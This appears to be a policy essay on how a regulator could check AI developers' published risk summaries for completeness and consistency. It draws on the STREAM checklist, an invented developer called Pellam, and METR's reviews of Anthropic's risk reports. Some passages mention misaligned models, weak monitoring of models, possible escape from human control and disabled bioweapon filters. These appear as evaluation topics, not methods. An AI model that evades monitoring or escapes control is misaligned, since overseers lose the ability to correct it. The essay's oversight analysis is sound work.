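A regulator could check an AI risk summary for missing definitions, unexplained gaps and contradictory numbers, much as NLM checks a trial record. Most of NLM's criteria have an obvious equivalent. But AI developers have no registered test plan or standard results table, their summaries contain written conclusions, and the developers may withhold evidence that the reviewer needs.

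### How NLM's criteria would translate

A reporting checklist called STREAM already covers much of what a review for form would check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for describing tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised the list after advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A developer's report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

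| NLM's rule for trial results | Equivalent check on an AI risk summary | Does STREAM cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each treatment has one name throughout, and the description of each group includes the dose | The developer names the exact model version it tested and states which safeguards were on | Yes. A developer that tested only a different version from the one it released must also estimate how far their abilities differ |
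| Sponsors report every pre-specified outcome or explain why data are missing | The developer reports every planned test or explains its absence | No. The criteria apply only to tests that the developer chooses to report |
| Participant numbers agree across tables | The numbers of questions and correct answers agree throughout the summary | Partly. The developer must give the number of questions, but no criterion concerns contradictions |
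| Every scale has a range and a direction | Every score has a unit, and every threshold has a number and a meaning | Yes. The developer must also state whether it set the threshold before the test |
| Written conclusions cannot replace data | Every conclusion points to a reported result | Yes. The developer must also state what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong |
| Sponsors may redact only personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information | The developer marks each redaction and gives a permitted reason | Partly. The developer can withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and provides a statement about them |

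The most serious gap in STREAM is that it doesn't check reported tests against planned ones. A developer could run five tests, report only the three with reassuring results and still get full marks. NLM's rule on pre-specified outcomes exists to prevent this kind of selective reporting in clinical trials.

Some of NLM's smaller rules would also be useful for AI risk summaries. If a sponsor has no data yet for an outcome, the *Results Quality Control Review Criteria* call for an expected reporting date. A developer that releases a model before finishing a test could also say when it expects to report the results.

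NLM requires each measure to make sense without the rest of the record. Under STREAM, the developer's report must similarly contain all the required information. If a test's designers published human experts' scores elsewhere, the developer gets credit for them only if its report repeats them.

A few of STREAM's criteria go beyond form. For example, developers should predict how well models will perform in the near future and state how long staff had to interpret the results before release. A developer may have no such prediction to report, so a regulator copying STREAM should probably make its comments on these criteria advisory.

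STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Regulators would need further criteria for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, and for experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues mention other checklists that could fill some gaps. One is "Audit Cards", which record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources and access to data.

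Nobody appears to have proposed an official review limited to form. McCaslin and colleagues invite regulators to use their checklist, STREAM, but they designed it for companies writing reports and outsiders reading them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, with the checklist, partly to find out which recommendations are hard to follow. Neither document gives an official the power to return a summary for correction.

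### A summary with four faults

Suppose Pellam, the invented developer of Corvid, releases a more capable model called Corvid 2 and publishes a one-page summary of its biology tests. A reviewer finds four faults in the summary. The comments in this table are also invented.

| What Pellam publishes | Comment from the reviewer | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested a recent version of the model." | The summary does not identify the model version. Please name it, state whether it is the one you released and list the safeguards that were on. | "We tested Corvid 2.0, the version we released, with its safety filter off." |
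| The text describes 120 test questions, but the results table covers 110. | The numbers of questions appear inconsistent. Please correct them or explain the difference. | "We wrote 120 questions but left out ten because our experts disagreed about the answers. Corvid 2 answered 106 of the other 110 correctly. Corvid answered 104." |
| "The score was below our level of concern." | The summary does not state a threshold. Please give the number, explain what crossing it would mean and say when you set it. | "Before the test, we decided that at least five more correct answers than Corvid would be a warning sign and require further testing." |
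| "Verdict: low risk." | The verdict does not point to a reported result, and "low" has no definition. Please add both. | "We consider the risk that Corvid 2 would help someone make a biological weapon to be low, meaning no greater than Corvid's, because it gave only two more correct answers." |

The ten missing questions could have changed the verdict. Corvid 2 was three correct answers short of the threshold, and would have crossed it if it had got three more of those ten right than Corvid did. The reviewer can see that 120 and 110 conflict without knowing any biology. Once Pellam has explained the difference, readers can ask how it chose which questions to leave out.

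The reviewer does not judge whether five is the right threshold, or whether a risk "no greater than Corvid's" is low enough. Pellam keeps its verdict, but readers can now see what the verdict means and which result supports it.

The corrected summary would pass the review even though the test was too easy to reveal the danger. The questions covered textbook facts, and Corvid already answered 95% of them correctly. Corvid 2 might be far better than Corvid at working out why a laboratory experiment failed, which is much more useful to someone making a weapon, but its score on this test could have risen by only six questions.

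A reviewer might notice this, as one might notice that the ibuprofen dose in the lumbrexin trial was too low. But whether a test is hard enough is a scientific question. McCaslin and colleagues accept the same limit, since a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed".

The review would still make the flaw easier for others to find. Pellam's first version did not mention Corvid's score, so nobody could tell that the test had almost no room for improvement. An expert reading the corrected version can see this at once. STREAM would help further by requiring an example question and a note on whether it is typical of the test.

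### Why the transfer is harder than it looks

The easy test also shows why a registered plan matters. Pellam tested the original Corvid on 50 difficult biology questions, then switched to textbook facts for Corvid 2. Someone reviewing an AI risk summary can compare it only with the developer's general framework, which does not have to list every test.

A regulator could require developers to file a dated list of tests and thresholds before they start testing the version they plan to release, and to publish the list with the summary. Developers sometimes discover new dangers during testing, so they should be free to change the list if they date and explain the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on two thresholds the company had changed since its previous report. A reviewer could check that such a section gives both the old and the new threshold.

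The plan would need to be specific. A plan that listed only "biology tests" would be no more useful than the trial registrations that listed only "anxiety" as an outcome.

Without standard tables and units, the numbers in an AI risk summary are hard to check. A reviewer can tell that a blood pressure reported in kilograms is an error, but a "40% success rate" for an AI model could be measured in several ways. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a developer could honestly report either 5% or 40%.

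Changes to a test cause similar confusion. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory knowledge, into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but readers could compare the new score with one from the original version only if they knew exactly what had changed.

Regulators could fix much of this by requiring a table with one row per test and columns for the model version, number of questions, answer format, attempts allowed, score, margin of error and threshold. Software could then reject a row with no threshold, and the reviewer would decide whether the entries make sense. The rule should standardise how developers report their tests without making them all run the same ones, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

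Even with a good table, the argument would still be in prose, and NLM keeps most prose out of trial records. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) contains eight main claims. Several include sub-claims, for example that a hidden fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Words like "unlikely" need definitions. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each "unlikely" to fail, and a disaster would require all three to fail. If "unlikely" means 30% and the failures are independent, the combined chance is 2.7%. If it means 5%, the chance is about 0.01%, more than 200 times lower. A reviewer can require a numerical range for each word, but deciding whether the failures are independent would mean judging the science.

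A helpful rule would therefore require developers to number their claims, define their terms, and list the results and assumptions behind each claim. The reviewer would check that each listed result exists and concerns the same subject as the claim. If Pellam claimed that its filter stops attackers but cited only Corvid 2's biology score, the reviewer could object that the score doesn't measure the filter. The reviewer would have to accept a test of the filter, even a weak one.

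Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. The first problem is a reason to require a standard format, but a format would not solve the second, because a developer can clearly describe an unreliable method.

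Redactions are the hardest problem, because a reviewer cannot check what a developer has removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

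The public and private versions of a report can also differ in how confident they sound. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public August report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. A reviewer with both versions could have asked Anthropic to include that uncertainty in the public one without judging how much AI was actually speeding up the research.

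The most useful rule would give the reviewer the full version in confidence. If that is impossible, an independent body could read the withheld parts and publish a short statement, so that readers know whether those parts matter without learning what they contain. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a possible model. METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

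### What METR's review found that a form review could not

METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows how much a form review would miss. In the report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with this as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

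A reviewer checking only form would have had no reason to object to the rating. The report already has much of the structure such a review would require, including numbered claims and sections on definitions and limitations. The disagreement was over which evidence supported the conclusion. This matters for later models. If the risk is low mainly because a model is not very capable, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same safeguards.

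METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone checking only the summary's form, with access to the full report, could have noticed that the public version left out examples relevant to a claim about monitoring. To recognise that the examples weakened the claim, they would have needed to understand how monitoring works and fails.

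Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer checking only form can confirm that the company has stated its threshold, but deciding whether a model has crossed it when the evidence is ambiguous is a substantive judgement.

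An earlier review by METR, from March (METR, 2026), came closer to separating form from substance. It assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and considered separately whether the report gave enough information and whether its analysis was rigorous. METR found the information generally clear, but it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. So even assessing clarity may require access that ordinary readers lack.

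A risk summary can present its information clearly and still not support its conclusion. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR also expected Anthropic to update the public report, so a substantive review can lead to corrections too.

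Some faults are outside the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges.

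Anthropic later used an AI model to search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filters were still off. A reviewer with only that report could not have discovered the problem, because finding it required access to the company's systems.

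### Should a regulator hold a faulty summary or publish it?

A regulator should usually publish a faulty summary at once, with its comments attached. Pellam can release Corvid 2 without official approval, so if the regulator held back the summary, people could use the model with no public account of its risks, and Pellam might prefer that.

The regulator could delay the model's release as well, which would give Pellam a strong reason to correct the summary quickly. But that would be a licensing system, and it would be odd to block a model over an undefined term while allowing one whose tests were too easy. A delay makes more sense if someone also reviews the summary's substance.

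The regulator would have to comment quickly because developers often replace their models. Suppose Pellam publishes its summary on 1 June and the regulator posts comments on 15 June. Under NLM's 25-day limit, Pellam would have until 10 July to reply. If it released Corvid 2.1 before then, the correction might describe a model that few people still used. A ten-day limit would be more practical for simple faults, with more time for those that require new analysis.

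### Who should do the review?

A public office could apply the same rules to every company and publish its comments without asking permission. New York's new office is an obvious candidate because it has the power to make rules, and developers will pay its costs. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff who understand AI testing.

Outside evaluators already have much of this expertise. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. However, a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and may keep a say over what the evaluator publishes.

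The field is also small. METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio both evaluate Anthropic's models, and staff from both helped write the STREAM checklist. Their experience probably improved it, but a regulator should decide the final criteria so that evaluators do not set the standard for work they may later be paid to assess.

It would probably be best for a public office to run the form review and for outside evaluators to check the redacted parts. The office could require developers to give the evaluators access, and forbid developers to veto the evaluators' statements.

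The workload should be manageable. If ten developers each published six summaries a year, the office would receive 60, fewer than NLM can expect in two working days. The summaries could be far longer than a trial record, but even if a reviewer spent two full weeks on each, the office would need about three full-time reviewers.

With so few summaries, the office could have two people review each one independently. It could then publish how often they agreed, which NLM has never done. McCaslin and colleagues clarified the criteria in STREAM after a similar small-scale test, in which five people used a draft to score two developers' reports.

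Low volume also has disadvantages. NLM can learn from hundreds of similar mistakes, but a reviewer of AI risk summaries would see only a few of each kind. Reviewers would also deal repeatedly with the same companies and might become reluctant to criticise them. Publishing every comment and reply would make leniency easier to spot.

### Objections

An official review could make a dangerous model look safe. If Pellam advertised that a regulator had "reviewed" Corvid 2, customers might take this as approval. The regulator could forbid such advertising, award no pass mark or seal, and put a short warning on the first page of every summary: "Staff checked this document for completeness and consistency. They did not assess whether the model is safe." The warning may not be enough, so the regulator should test it on ordinary readers first. If many still believed that officials had approved the model,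 the review could do more harm than good.

Companies may also learn to satisfy the checklist without telling readers anything useful. ECHA's experience with the charcoal dossier shows how badly this can go when software does the checking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent it by replacing vague questions, such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?", with specific ones, such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key. A company can still lie in its answers, but the state laws penalise false statements about catastrophic risk.

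A strict review of form could also discourage useful testing, because a developer that runs ten tests has more chances to make mistakes than one that runs two. To reduce this problem, the regulator could make its comments on extra tests advisory, as long as the developer identifies the model version and does not contradict itself. Requiring a minimum set of risks to assess would also help, but lawmakers or expert regulators should choose that set, not the form reviewer, because the choice is a matter of substance.

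Reviewers might also begin to judge the science. A reviewer who first asks a developer to state a threshold might later ask for a better one. To prevent this, the law could copy REACH's ban on judging the quality of data. The regulator could also require every comment to cite a numbered criterion, publish a list of acceptable reasons for omitting a test, and let developers appeal to someone outside the review team.

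Under a strict ban, a reviewer who saw that Pellam's test was too easy could not say so in the review. The regulator should therefore let reviewers refer serious concerns to a separate body that can judge the substance, without delaying the form review. The EU's AI Office could handle both the form review and the referrals itself. A state would need to create such a body or pay for outside experts.

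In the United States, a developer might also argue that the rules violate its right to free speech, which includes some protection against having to speak. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have been more suspicious of laws that make companies give opinions. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

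A form review is easier to defend than a rule that makes companies adopt the government's view of a risk. The number of questions, the model version and the score are facts. The reviewer's published comments are the government's own speech, so the company does not have to endorse them. Requiring a verdict is harder to defend, because "low risk" is a controversial opinion. A cautious law could require a developer to report its tests, thresholds and release decision. If the developer chose to publish a conclusion, it would also have to identify the results that support it. Courts could still strike down such a law, since they disagree about which facts are uncontroversial and how far the 1985 rule extends beyond advertising.
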